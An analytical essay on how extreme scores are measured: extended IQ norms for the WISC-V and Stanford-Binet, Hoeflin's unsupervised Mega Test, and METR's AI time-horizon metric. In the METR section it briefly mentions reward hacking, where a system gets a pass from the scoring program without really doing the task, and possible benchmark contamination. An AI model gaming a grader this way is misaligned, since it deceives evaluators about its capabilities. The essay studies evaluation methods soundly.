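Pearson had published similar tables for the previous edition, the WISC-IV, in February 2008. Silverman describes how they came about. Psychologists who tested very able children had seen some of them keep answering correctly long after reaching 19, and one, Betty Meckstroth, counted the extra points. Some children were 13 points past the minimum for a 19 on Vocabulary. Another psychologist, Sylvia Rimm, calculated ratio IQs for the WISC-IV from the age equivalents in its manual, and Pearson developed its own table after discussions with her. For children under ten, the table raised the maximum score to between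 180 and 210, depending on age and composite, while no earlier Wechsler test had gone above 160.

### A six-year-old's score on Matrix Reasoning

Matrix Reasoning, a subtest with a maximum of 32 points, asks a child to choose the piece that completes a pattern. For children aged between 6 years 0 months and 6 years 3 months, the top of the table looks like this:

| Raw score | Ordinary scaled score | Extended scaled score | Standard deviations above average | Children at or above this level under a normal curve |
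|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 19 | 19 | 3.0 | 1 in 740 |
| 22 | 19 | 20 | 3.3 | 1 in 2,300 |
| 23 | 19 | 22 | 4.0 | 1 in 31,600 |
| 24 | 19 | 24 | 4.7 | 1 in 650,000 |
| 25 | 19 | 26 | 5.3 | 1 in 21 million |
| 26 to 32 | 19 | 28 | 6.0 | 1 in a billion |

Five more raw points move a child from three standard deviations above average to six. Between 22 and 26 points, each additional point adds two to the scaled score. The answers are multiple choice, so one lucky guess can move a child from a score reached by 1 in 650,000 to one reached by 1 in 21 million. The extended table also has a ceiling, because every child with 26 to 32 points, the maximum, gets a scaled score of 28.

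The best argument for the extension is that these children haven't run out of questions. The WISC-V uses the same Matrix Reasoning questions for six-year-olds and sixteen-year-olds, so a six-year-old with 21 points still has many harder ones left. A six-year-old who earns 26 points has shown more ability than one who earns 21, but the ordinary table gives both the same scaled score.

The table also specifies how far each of the two children is from the average, but this is much less secure than their ranking. At any time, the world has a little over 40 million children aged between 6:0 and 6:3, so if only one in a billion could score 28, there would usually be no such child.

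The tables for older children give a more believable picture of what 26 points means:

| Age | Scaled score for 26 points |
|---|---|
| 6:0–6:3 | 28 |
| 6:4–6:7 | 26 |
| 6:8–6:11 | 24 |
| 7:0–7:3 | 22 |
| 7:4–7:7 | 21 |
| 7:8–7:11 | 20 |
| 8:0–8:3 | 19 |

A child who earns 26 points just after turning six is doing as well as an eight-year-old in roughly the top 1 in 740. This is remarkable, even though the score is less extreme among eight-year-olds than among six-year-olds. The score's rarity among six-year-olds changes much faster with age. If the same child took the test a few weeks later, after reaching 6:4, the same answers would be about 50 times as common according to the normal curve.

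The extension raises the ceiling less for teenagers. At 16 years 8 months, a perfect score on Similarities or on Figure Weights, a subtest about balancing scales, still gives a scaled score of only 19. A teenager of that age with perfect scores on all seven subtests would get a full-scale IQ of 180, compared with 206 for a child who had just turned six.

### What the norm sample can support

The norm sample had 2,200 children, or about 67 for each four-month age band. In a sample this size, almost no one would score more than three standard deviations above average on a given subtest. Pearson can smooth the tables across ages, so that eight-year-olds' results help set the scores of seven-year-olds, but this doesn't add high-scoring children to the sample.

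Raiford and colleagues report that 16 of the 2,200 children in the WISC-V sample had any composite of 150 or more. This is close to what a normal curve predicts, which is about one child for each of the test's 14 composites. The WISC-IV sample was the same size, and no child in it had a full-scale IQ of 150 or more. Almost all the norms above 150 in both editions are therefore extrapolated.

Raiford and colleagues made the WISC-V tables using the norm sample, a separate group of highly gifted children and the usual procedures of the publisher, Pearson. The gifted group could help show how such children's answers vary, but not how rare the children are. To work out their rarity, Pearson would need to know how many ordinary children psychologists would have had to test to find them. Makers of high-range tests who rely on volunteers have the same problem.

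No data could have settled how many IQ points the composite tables should also add for each extra point above the ordinary range of scores. Within that range, one extra point in the sum of the seven subtests adds about one IQ point on average, since a sum of 70 corresponds to an IQ of about 100 and a sum of 130 to an IQ of 160. Above that, an extra point adds about 0.8. If the lower range's rate had continued, the top of the table would have been about 226 instead of 210.

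An IQ of 210 is more than seven standard deviations above average. In a normal distribution, about one person in nine trillion would score that high, and nine trillion is many times the number of people who have ever lived. Nobody can check such a figure, so a score of 210, unlike one of 115, can't mean that a known share of children score lower.

The printed margins of error don't reflect this uncertainty. The 95% interval is 152 to 163 for a full-scale IQ of 160 and 200 to 211 for an IQ of 210, both 11 points wide. Kelley's formula for regression to the mean gives about the same intervals if the test's reliability is 0.96 at every level. Regression to the mean also explains why the interval for a verbal comprehension score of 210 is 194 to 209, which excludes the score itself. But constant reliability is hard to believe at a level where a single question can add two points to a subtest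 score. The intervals also cover only chance error in the child's answers, not error in the table.

### The 108 gifted children

To validate the new tables, Raiford and colleagues used the scores of 108 children that psychologists from the National Association for Gifted Children (NAGC) had supplied. Their average age was 9.6 and 71% were boys. The researchers compared their scores under the ordinary and extended norms:

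| | Average, ordinary | Average, extended | Highest, ordinary | Highest, extended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal comprehension | 140.7 | 143.5 | 155 | 180 |
| Fluid reasoning | 128.6 | 129.7 | 155 | 171 |
| Working memory | 121.9 | 122.6 | 155 | 162 |
| Processing speed | 112.7 | 112.9 | 144 | 148 |
| Full-scale IQ | 134.9 | 136.3 | 156 | 162 |

About 43% of the children gained on full-scale IQ. The average for the whole group rose by 1.4 points, so those who gained did so by an average of a little over 3 points. The effect on verbal comprehension scores was larger, and their standard deviation rose from 10.2 to 13.1.

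Raiford and colleagues conclude that the extended norms distinguish better among highly gifted children. The scores do spread out more, but this would almost certainly happen whether or not the new numbers were accurate, because a child with 19 on a subtest can only stay at 19 or go up. NAGC's experts also confirmed that the children's scores were as expected. This is some evidence against gross errors, but the experts already believed that the ordinary tables underestimated such children.

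Checking whether the extended scores are accurate would require outside evidence. Researchers could give a harder test to children who all scored 19 under the ordinary norms and see whether those with 26 on the extended scale did better than those with 20. They could also retest the children a year later, or follow them into adult life as SMPY did with early SAT scores. The comparison of 108 children includes none of these checks. It also provides no evidence about the upper part of the tables, because no child in the group scored above 26 on any subtest or above 162 on full-scale IQ.

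The group does provide some evidence against the rarities that the normal curve implies. Similarities, Matrix Reasoning and Digit Span, which tests memory for numbers, each had at least one child who scored 26. If 26 were a 1 in 21 million score, the United States would have only about two children aged 6 to 16 at that level on each subtest. A request to psychologists would be unlikely to find one for each of the three subtests. The tables probably overstate how exceptional these scores are, or else the real distribution has more very high scorers than a normal curve.

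The people who created the tables had a stake in them. Susan Raiford, the lead author, worked for Pearson, which sells the test. Linda Silverman and Barbara Gilman were at the Gifted Development Center in Denver, which tests gifted children, and Silverman had argued for years that ordinary norms failed them. NAGC had asked for the new norms. These interests don't make the tables wrong, and these were the people with access to enough very able children, but they are a reason to want independent validation. Raiford and colleagues also warn that the extended norms are not useful for most children.

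The group's averages also suggest that ceilings are not the main reason gifted children often have lower full-scale IQs than their psychologists expect. The children averaged about 141 in verbal comprehension and 113 in processing speed (quick clerical tasks such as copying symbols), a gap of 28 points. Removing the ceilings added 1.4 points to the average full-scale IQ. Gilman's *Important News for Gifted Children tested on the WISC-V* describes a larger study of 390 gifted children from seven American sites, whose scores also showed unusual patterns. That study is the basis for NAGC's *Use of the WISC-V for Gifted and Twice Exceptional Identification*, which recommends the test as one part of a broader assessment.

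### The Stanford-Binet 5 up to 225

The fifth edition of the Stanford-Binet (SB5) has an even longer scale. Its ordinary IQs run from 40 to 160, and Roid's *SB5 Interpretive Manual* (2003) added an Extended IQ that runs from 10 to 225. According to Silverman, the highest score among the 4,800 people in the norm sample was 148, so none of them scored in the range from 161 to 225 that the Extended IQ adds at the top.

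The SB5 uses the Rasch model, which is more sophisticated than counting extra points. Its norm sample included adults as well as children, so the publisher could estimate the difficulty of hard questions from people old enough to answer them. When a seven-year-old answers the same questions, the resulting estimate of ability is based on real data. Converting that estimate to an IQ means deciding how many standard deviations it lies above the average for seven-year-olds, and the data for that step are again lacking.

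In *Use of the SB5 in the Assessment of High Abilities*, a bulletin from the test's publisher, Ruf (2003) expects Extended IQs to be extremely rare because they must match the frequencies of the normal curve. Silverman reports that few children had qualified for one. A scale that continues to 225 makes no difference for most gifted children. A group of 202 gifted children averaged only 124 on the SB5, and about a third of the children who qualified for gifted programmes on other tests would have missed the usual cutoff of 130.

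### Why some psychologists kept using Form L-M

Some specialists preferred a much older test. Form L-M, the 1960 version of the Stanford-Binet, still used mental ages and last had new norms in 1972. Its manual doesn't use the simple ratio IQ directly but adjusts it for age:

IQ = (ratio IQ − average ratio IQ at that age) × K + 100

K is a number close to 1 that keeps the standard deviation near 16. If the average ratio IQ at a child's age is 102 and K is 0.95, a ratio IQ of 180 becomes 174. The printed tables stopped at about 163, but an examiner could use the formula to calculate higher scores. The highest result Silverman reports from the Gifted Development Center is above 262.

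In *Current Use of the Stanford Binet, Form L-M*, Gilman and Revel explain the centre's practice in the late 1990s. A child first took a current Wechsler test. If the child reached the 99th percentile on at least two verbal subtests, the examiner also gave Form L-M, much as a talent search follows a school test with the SAT. They describe two children whom a school could easily treat alike without the second test, because both score 145 on the Wechsler test. One also scores 145 on Form L-M and might do well in honours classes, perhaps after skipping a grade. The other scores 195 on Form L-M and may need to move ahead by several years.

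Silverman gives 17 reasons for keeping Form L-M, and several concern its content rather than its scores. The test has demanding verbal reasoning questions and hardly any time limits, and a child can reach the highest levels through strength in one area. Newer tests often rewarded speed. On the third edition of the WISC, a twelve-year-old who solved every Block Design problem correctly but earned no time bonuses got a scaled score of 9, which is below average. This is a good reason not to use the full-scale IQ for a careful, slow child, but a different composite can solve the problem without returning to a test from 1960.

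In 1997 John Wasserman, who directed psychological assessments at Riverside, the test's publisher, wrote to Silverman that her continued use of Form L-M was "reasonable and sound". Riverside had no other test with a high enough ceiling at the time. Its later guidelines still allowed Form L-M as a supplement to the SB5, provided examiners made clear that the two kinds of score were not comparable.

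### What the gap between the tests means

Children usually score much higher on Form L-M than on newer tests. The Gifted Development Center compared 20 children's scores on Form L-M and the third edition of the WISC. They averaged 173 on Form L-M, with scores from 151 to 191, and 134 on the WISC. The gap for individual children ranged from 14 to 60 points. In another group, 25 children with Form L-M scores from 170 to more than 235 averaged 130 on the SB5.

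Gilman and Revel attribute at most 10 points of such gaps to the age of the norms and the rest to Form L-M's higher ceiling. They leave out at least three other causes. First, scores based on ratios of ages produce far more high values than a normal curve does, as Terman's and Hollingworth's results had already shown. Second, the tests differ in content. Third, children chosen for high scores on one test tend to score closer to the mean on another. If the two tests correlate at 0.8, this regression to the mean alone would bring a group chosen for high Form L-M scores from an average of 173 on that test down to about 155 on the WISC.

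Ruf distinguishes a high ceiling, which means that a test has hard questions, from a high range of scores, which means only that its table contains large numbers. Form L-M mainly has a high range of scores. By Ruf's account, an exceptionally able child can run out of questions at age 10 or 11, and few clinicians found the test useful for bright children over 10. Ruf accepts that higher scores on it indicate higher ability, but not that they show how many children are that able, because specialists had found far more high scorers than the percentiles imply.

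The age of the norms is a separate dispute. Average performance on IQ tests rose by about a third of a point per year for much of the twentieth century, a trend known as the Flynn effect, so old norms inflate scores. Wasserman argued that nobody had shown this to be true of very able children, and that most of the change probably occurred near the average. He may be right, but the burden of proof lies with those who use the norms, which are now more than fifty years old. Even a small shift matters when psychologists count high scorers. If the old norms inflate every score by 9 points, a child who scores 170 should have scored 161, which might not change any decision about schooling, but about eight times as many children will score above 160.

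As with the SAT, the clinicians' case is strongest for decisions about teaching. Form L-M can help a school judge whether a seven-year-old is ready to move ahead three years, even if nobody knows whether the child's ability is as rare as 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 10 million. The SB5 also reports age equivalents, which Ruf recommends for grouping pupils. The publisher can check these scores by testing ordinary older children.

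## The Mega Test and other unsupervised high-range IQ tests

Pearson extended the score table of an existing test, but some amateur test authors wrote much harder questions for adults. The best known of these tests is the Mega Test by Ronald Hoeflin, an American librarian, which the popular science magazine Omni printed in April 1985. Hoeflin meant it to identify adults at the one-in-a-million level, an IQ of about 176 on his scale, which has a standard deviation of 16. Readers worked on it at home and mailed him their answers. It was modeled on Kevin Langdon's Adult Intelligence Test, which Omni had published in 1979 and about 27,000 people eventually took.

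### The questions

The Mega Test has 24 verbal analogies, 12 spatial problems, 6 number series and 6 other numerical problems (Redvaldsen, 2020, *Do the Mega and Titan Tests Yield Accurate Results?*). It had no time limit, though the instructions suggested spending no more than a month on it. Test-takers could use reference books and pocket calculators, and there was no penalty for wrong answers. A few analogies are easy ("NIGHT is to DAY as NOCTURNAL is to?"), and a thesaurus makes several others much easier.

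A problem from the Titan Test, which Hoeflin published in Omni in 1990, gives a better idea of the hard questions. An ant sits at each corner of a tetrahedron, and each ant walks along a randomly chosen edge to the next corner. What is the probability that no two ants meet? The four ants have three choices each, which gives 81 outcomes, few enough to list by hand. The same question about a dodecahedron has 20 ants and about 3.5 billion outcomes, so the solver needs a better method.

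The questions were hard enough to avoid an ordinary ceiling effect. Among the first 3,258 readers to send in answers, the average score was 15 out of 48, only 21 people scored 40 or more, and the highest score was 45.

### How Hoeflin turned answers into IQs

A random sample would need about ten million people to include ten at the one-in-a-million level. Hoeflin instead asked his volunteers what they had scored on other tests. He explains the procedure in his fourth norming report, from May 1987. The report is in the online archive of the Mega Society, a club he founded for people at the one-in-a-million level.

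Hoeflin used reported scores from five tests, including the Stanford-Binet, the Wechsler test for adults (WAIS) and Langdon's test. For each test, he ranked the reported IQs and the same people's Mega Test scores separately, then matched the two lists by position. For example, nine people reported an IQ of 132 or less on the California Test of Mental Maturity. In the same group, nine people answered 7 or fewer questions correctly on the Mega Test, so 7 correct answers corresponded to an IQ of 132. He repeated this at intervals of a quarter of a standard deviation and averaged the results for the five tests.

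Between 2 and 3.5 standard deviations above average, the results fell on nearly a straight line. Above that they fell below the line, and Hoeflin recommended extending the line instead of using the data. Above 4.5 standard deviations, he had too few reported scores to use. About 90 people had exceeded the score he assigned to 1 in 30,000, and 9 had exceeded the score for 1 in 300,000. He reasoned that about 3 should be at the one-in-a-million level, so he set that level at 45 correct answers and adjusted the curve to fit.

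This last step assumes that people at the one-in-a-million level were no more likely to take the test than people at 1 in 30,000. Earlier in the same report, Hoeflin called his second norming an oversimplification because it made the same kind of assumption, when the brightest people were probably the most likely to volunteer.

### The weakness of the reported scores

Matching two lists by position produces a conversion table even if the lists are unrelated, so Hoeflin could have converted his volunteers' heights into IQs the same way. The table is meaningful only if people who do well on one test also tend to do well on the other, and the evidence for this is mixed. Redvaldsen gives correlations with the Mega Test of about 0.56 for two of the older tests, but 0.37 for the Stanford-Binet and only 0.14 for the WAIS. Langdon, in *Reply to Rick Rosner on Comparative Statistics*, found an overall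 correlation of 0.36 in 98 pairs of scores.

These figures probably understate the relation in the general population, because most of the volunteers had fairly similar IQs. But one person who reported a WAIS IQ of 164 got 15 right on the Mega Test, which was the average, while the highest Mega scorer among those who reported a WAIS result had an IQ of 133.

Weak correlations matter most for the highest scorers. The volunteers had an average IQ of about 137 on their earlier tests, with a standard deviation of roughly 10. A Mega score of 43 is 3.4 standard deviations above their average. If the correlation is 0.36, the expected IQ on another test for someone with that score is about 137 + 0.36 × 3.4 × 10 = 149. If the correlation is 0.6, it is about 157. Both estimates are far below 176, although errors and ceilings in the other tests lower them.

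Nobody checked the reported scores, and people who had taken several tests could report only their highest score. Many of the Stanford-Binet IQs were above the highest score an adult could get, so Redvaldsen suspects that people were reporting results from childhood. The average reported IQ also differed between tests, at 135 for the Cattell and 145 for the Stanford-Binet on the same scale.

The ordinary tests also had ceilings well below the level Hoeflin wanted to reach. He noted that most of them had dropped out at 4.5 standard deviations, and that his result there may have depended on Langdon's test. The upper end of the Mega Test's scale may therefore have rested largely on another test that volunteers had taken at home.

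### The moving one-in-a-million score

Hoeflin revised his norms several times. According to figures from his sixth norming report that Langdon published on the Mega Society's website, 3,920 people had taken the test by May 1989. The table shows how many of them reached the one-in-a-million level by each estimate:

| Estimate | Score for one in a million | Test-takers at or above it |
|---|---|---|
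| Omni, April 1985 | 42 | 25 |
| Fourth norming, May 1987 | 45 | 4 |
| Provisional figure, February 1988 | 41 | 40 |
| Sixth norming, May 1989 | 43 | 13 |
| Hoeflin's proposal, March 1998 | 46 | 2 |

Miyaguchi reports in *Uncommonly Difficult IQ Tests* that John Sununu, then governor of New Hampshire, got 44 questions right on the Mega Test. The estimated rarity of that score was 1 in 500,000 on the fourth norming, 1 in 10 million on the provisional figures, and about 1 in 3 million on the sixth norming.

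In *Editorial* (1988), Hoeflin explains that the provisional figure came from a society member's suggested method, which compares problems in a chain. Suppose one in ten average people can solve problem B, so B marks the top 10%. Among people with slightly higher scores, a tenth as many solve problem C as solve B, so C marks the top 1%. Six steps reach one in a million. But errors multiply along the chain. If the true ratio at each step were 8 instead of 10, six steps would reach only 1 in 262,000. In Hoeflin's simplified example, each ratio also depends on a single person who solved the harder problem, and a person may solve a hard problem through luck or special knowledge.

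The norms in use in the 1990s relied on 222 self-reported SAT scores. In 1987 Hoeflin had left the SAT out of the norming because its relation to the general population was "somewhat speculative". The comparison with SAT scores went up to 39 correct answers, equivalent to an IQ of 168, and IQs above that were extrapolated.

Hoeflin (1997), in *Excerpt from a Letter from Ronald K. Hoeflin*, defended a bend near the top of the curve, which put the one-in-a-million level at a score of 43. He argued that it mirrored a bend he had found at the bottom. But in his 1987 report he had attributed the bottom bend to the easy analogies he had included to get everyone started, and the test has no counterpart to these at the top. In *Excerpt from a Letter from Ron Hoeflin on Mega Test Renorming* (1998), he leaned towards a straight line, which would raise the level to 46.

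The difference determined who could join the Mega Society. In *Excerpt from Chris Cole's Editorial in Noesis #134*, Cole suggested that members debate the adjustment in the society's journal before a vote. Langdon thought it was "stretching things considerably" to call either test accurate within a couple of points of its ceiling, and proposed lowering the entry standard to about 1 in 300,000.

For the sixth norming to be right, people at the one-in-a-million level must have been far more likely than other adults to take the test. The United States had about 180 million adults at the time, so about 180 of them should have been at that level. If the 13 people who scored 43 or more were all American and all at that level, then about 7% of such people took the test, compared with about 0.002% of adults in general. Such strong self-selection is possible for a puzzle in a science magazine, but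 the data can't confirm it.

### Redvaldsen's norms and the Titan Test

Redvaldsen tried to improve the norms using the original 3,258 results. He set a score of 15 at an IQ of 137, based on the IQs that 121 people had reported from three of the older tests. He then assumed that the 1,566 readers who scored 15 or more were distributed like the top end of a normal curve. By this method, Hoeflin's latest norms are 5 IQ points too high at 20 correct answers and 11 points too high at 40.

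Redvaldsen also concludes that the Mega Test probably reaches the one-in-a-million level, at 46, 47 or 48 correct answers. None of the 3,258 readers scored that high, and on his assumptions a group of this size would probably contain nobody at that level. His method also has the weakness that Hoeflin noticed in 1987. If the most able people were more likely to volunteer, the true IQs for high scores would be higher than Redvaldsen estimates.

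The Titan Test is the clearest example of the problem. Hoeflin designed it to be harder than the Mega Test, and the 83 people who reported scores on both averaged 22.5 on the Titan and 24.6 on the Mega. Yet Redvaldsen's calculations give the Titan a lower ceiling, with a perfect score only about as rare as 1 in 100,000, partly because fewer people took it. His method spread 167 people along the top of the normal curve for the Titan and 1,566 for the Mega, and the best of 1,566 people will automatically come out as rarer than the best of 167. He also had to set the starting point of the Titan scale from the Mega scores of just eight people.

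Writing harder questions raised the ceiling by keeping very able people from tying at the maximum score, but it didn't establish how rare a given score was. Hoeflin's scale depended on volunteers throughout, whereas norms built from a representative sample at least provide sound data in the middle of the range from which to extrapolate.

### Carlson's review and the case for untimed problems

Roger Carlson reviewed the Mega Test in 1991 for *Test Critiques*, a reference series on psychological tests. He found Hoeflin's approach inventive but thought Hoeflin read far too much into weak data from a self-selected sample. He also objected to unsupervised testing because a person's score depended partly on access to a good library. He accepted that Hoeflin had no practical way to test a large group under controlled conditions.

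Carlson also argued that a test of 48 questions can't support such fine distinctions. If the questions are about equally hard, the standard error for someone who gets 43 right is about two questions. On the fourth norming, 41 right was a 1 in 175,000 score and 45 right was a 1 in 1,000,000 score, so the range within one standard error of 43 covers a nearly sixfold difference in rarity.

The best argument for the test is that it rewards depth of thought over speed. Cedric Stratton, a chemistry professor who belonged to one of Hoeflin's societies, wrote that each question on a conventional test samples only a few seconds of thinking. Scientific problems can take weeks, and a timed test can't show whether someone will eventually solve one. Redvaldsen adds that when people can use reference books, the test measures how well they apply knowledge, and they have one less opportunity to cheat.

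But a month-long test also measures persistence and free time, as Redvaldsen acknowledges. Stratton admitted that he did "just enough" on his first attempt to reach the entry score, which the society then raised. Redvaldsen did not examine whether the scores predict anything. To show that the Mega Test measures something important that timed tests miss, researchers would need to follow high scorers and compare their achievements with those of people who did equally well on ordinary tests.

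### Help, second attempts and leaked answers

Hoeflin could not know who had answered the test questions. Someone using the name Eric Hart got 47 right, one of the highest scores on record. Miyaguchi reports that this was Christopher Langan, who had already taken the test and scored 42. The membership list that Hoeflin published in February 1988 includes both names, with different addresses. Langan later argued that the 47 should count as a first attempt, because he had first aimed only for 42, the score that Omni had given as the Mega Society's standard.

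Hoeflin also could not tell whether someone had help. The Titan Test prohibited computers, but *A Letter from Glen Wooten* points out that nothing stopped people from using software or writing their own programs. A program would help greatly with the problem about ants on a dodecahedron.

Answers also began to circulate. Cole (1992), in *Guest Editorial*, described a man who posted two questions on the Internet because he was angry about being marked wrong on them. Langdon (1998), in *Admission Tests*, called the publication of answers a serious problem and expected that Hoeflin would soon have to retire the test. In late 1999, so much of the test appeared in public forums that Miyaguchi removed it from his website. The Mega Society eventually suspended the use of both the Mega and Titan tests for admission. Cole, in *How to Protect High-Range Tests*, wrote that half the answers were easy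 to find online, though Wooten thought this was an exaggeration.

Cole also saw a more basic problem. It was unclear how anyone could norm a new test without making it useless, since anyone who helps calibrate the questions can pass them on. AI developers face the same problem when test questions end up in training data. In 2004 Cole and other members were working on an online test that would never use the same question twice. That makes leaks less damaging, but the author then has to know how hard each new question is before anyone has answered it.

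### The Guinness record

From the mid-1980s until 1989, the Guinness Book of World Records listed the American columnist Marilyn vos Savant as the person with the highest IQ. According to Mental Floss' *What Is the Highest IQ Ever Recorded?*, her claim rested on the Stanford-Binet and the Mega Test. Warne (2026), in *Who Is Marilyn vos Savant?*, traces her most commonly cited score, 228, to a Stanford-Binet test she took in 1956, at age ten, and says that nobody could earn such a score by modern standards.

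Marilyn vos Savant's IQ of 228 was a ratio IQ based on a ceiling score. According to a psychology textbook from Macmillan, she answered every question on a test for adults, which gave her a mental age of 22 years 11 months. On her first attempt at the Mega Test, she got 46 questions right, which was an IQ of 186 by Hoeflin's sixth norming and "170+" by Redvaldsen's. Guinness dropped its highest-IQ category in 1990 because it considered IQ scores too unreliable to document, according to *This is the highest IQ recorded in the world in 2026* in BBC Science Focus.

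## METR's time horizon and the end of its task suite

Hoeflin wanted to work out how rare each Mega Test score was, but he couldn't without a representative sample of very able people. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, uses a scale based on how long a skilled person would need for the tasks a system can do, which doesn't depend on rarity. Thomas Kwa, Ben West and their METR colleagues introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A system's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it has a 50% chance of success.

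Most benchmarks report the percentage of questions a system gets right, which can't go above 100. A time horizon has no upper limit, but METR needs sufficiently long tasks to measure it, and by the spring of 2026 it had almost none that were long enough for the best systems.

### From timed people to a horizon

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has written instructions and a program that marks the result as pass or fail. The shortest tasks take a person a few seconds, and the longest, such as hard problems in machine-learning research, take more than a day of work.

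*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page with the current estimates, explains how METR times people. METR hires professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI systems, and asks them to work as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person finishes in one hour and another in four, the task counts as two hours long. When METR has no reliable human times, it generally uses an expert's estimate.

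To test an AI system, METR connects it to software that lets it use tools and run commands, and has it attempt each task, usually six or eight times. Staff then check suspicious runs for reward hacking, in which a system gets a pass from the scoring program without really doing the task. A full evaluation takes at least one to two weeks.

METR then fits a logistic curve to each system's results:

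P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (ln h − ln t)))

Here P is the chance of success, t is the task's length in human time, h is the 50% horizon, and β is the slope, which determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is close to the Rasch model, with ln h as the system's ability and ln t as the task's difficulty. When t equals h, P is 50%. Solving for the length at which P is 80% gives:

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

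The 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon when the slope is 1, and about a tenth when the slope is 0.6.

The two hours in a two-hour horizon are how long the tasks take people, and AI systems are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, so a system's chance on a particular two-hour task can be much higher or lower. METR gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, whose horizon was a little over two hours on METR's original tasks. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. So the time a task takes a person leaves out much of what makes the task hard for a particular system.

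### Human time and mental age

Terman's mental age and METR's human time both turn a test result into a unit that people already understand, years of age for Terman and hours of skilled work for METR.

The unit makes sense only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI systems. When METR announced the method in March 2025, it reported that this held for its software tasks, where the time people needed strongly predicted whether an AI system would succeed. It suggested that AI agents struggled more with stringing many steps together than with the individual steps.

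Unlike a deviation IQ, a time horizon doesn't require a norm sample. Pearson would need to test millions of children to find out how rare an extreme Wechsler score is. METR needs only a few people who can finish a given task. But the top of METR's scale depends on judgment, as the top of Terman's mental age scale did. Terman chose the credits for his hardest tasks, and most task lengths at the top of METR's scale are experts' guesses.

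The professionals METR times start with no knowledge of the project, like a new hire or a freelancer, and somebody who already knew the code would often be much faster. An eight-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a system can replace a day of an experienced employee's work. METR also calculates task lengths from successful attempts only, so a task can count as two hours long even though some professionals failed it.

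### The suite runs out

According to METR's *February 2026 progress report*, most of the tasks used for the original time horizons took people eight hours or less. In January 2026 METR released a larger suite, Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks instead of 170. It has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but none longer than 30 hours. METR had human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest.

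The new tasks reduced the uncertainty only briefly. On the old suite, the upper end of the 95% interval for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times its estimated horizon. On the new suite, it was 2.3 times the estimate of 5 hours 20 minutes. Three weeks later METR added Claude Opus 4.6, with a horizon of about 12 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, gives its 95% interval as 5.3 to 66 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The upper end was 5.5 times the estimate, so the uncertainty was larger than it had been for Opus 4.5 on the old suite. If horizons double every 131 days, as METR had calculated for models released since 2023, the interval covers about 16 months of progress.

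The interval extends much further upwards than downwards because few tasks were too hard for Opus 4.6. Of the suite's 19 software engineering tasks with estimated lengths of more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least once and four reliably. If a system solved every task on every attempt, the formula would give no finite horizon, for the same reason that a child who scores 20 out of 20 has no best estimate of ability.

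On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's next major model, to its chart and posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours "are unreliable with our current task suite". A result above 16 hours shows that the tasks are too easy for a system, but gives little idea of how much too easy. A month earlier, the journalist Timothy B. Lee had suggested in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that the chart might soon be obsolete.

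### How better results can lower the horizon

As the suite ran out of hard tasks, the estimates depended more on METR's statistical choices. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, published in March 2026 by Alexander Barry of METR, analyses how much those choices mattered. It followed the discovery of a mistake in how METR fitted its curves. Until 3 March, METR had used regularisation, a penalty that in this case pulled every slope towards zero and made the curves too shallow. This raised the 50% horizon for the strongest systems, and correcting it lowered some recent estimates by up to 20%.

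Barry also found that the curve is very sensitive to failures on easy tasks. When he changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were better. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours.

The real results give an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes, which implies a slope of roughly 0.6. For the altered results the slope is about 0.9. The two curves predict approximately these chances of success:

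| Task length | Real results | No failures under 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% | 99.7% |
| 15 minutes | 91% | 96% |
| 2 hours | 74% | 80% |
| 5 hours | 63% | 63% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 43% |
| 30 hours | 37% | 25% |

Maximum likelihood penalises a curve heavily for a confident prediction that turns out wrong. If the curve gives a system a 99.9% chance on a one-minute task and the system fails, the penalty is ten times as large as for a failure on a task with a 50% chance. AI systems do occasionally fail very easy tasks, so the fitted curve is shallower. A shallower curve also falls more slowly as tasks get longer, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length.

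If the suite had included enough tasks of 50 or 100 hours, Opus 4.6 would presumably have failed most of them, and the fitted curve would have dropped at shorter task lengths. Without them, the curve still gives it a 37% chance of completing a 30-hour task. The estimate of how long a task Opus 4.6 could complete half the time therefore depended partly on how often it failed tasks that take a person a few minutes.

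Barry tried about ten other ways to fit the data. One allowed for a small chance of failure on even the easiest task, and others used curves with different shapes or no fixed shape. For Opus 4.6, the reasonable alternatives differed by a factor of about 1.5 at the 50% level and 2 at the 80% level, and most gave a lower 50% horizon than METR's method. The version that best predicted results on task families left out of the fitting gave all AI systems the same slope and put Opus 4.6 at roughly 8 hours 20 minutes. Nearly all the alternatives fell within METR's published interval, but this is weak support because the interval runs from 5 to 66 hours.

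### Public tasks and unreliable times

Answers can leak, as with the Mega Test, and an AI system's training data may then include them. About 15% of METR's tasks are public. When METR left these out, most systems' 50% horizons changed by only 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

Nearly all of this drop came from the suite's five tasks from RE-Bench, a collection of machine-learning research problems. On four of the five, Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0% to 50% of its attempts and Opus 4.6 in 86% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Opus 4.6 is also unusually good at problems like these, which require making a program perform as well as possible. Barry suspects that the drop mostly shows how much a handful of tasks can move an estimate. That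 seems likely, and it would mean the horizon is imprecise even if the model had not trained on the tasks.

The human times are uncertain too. Barry estimates that 80% of individual timings are within about a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of experts' estimates are within a factor of 4. Regression to the mean applies to these times as it does to high IQ scores. The longest recorded times are disproportionately ones that are too high by chance, so systems that solve those tasks get too much credit.

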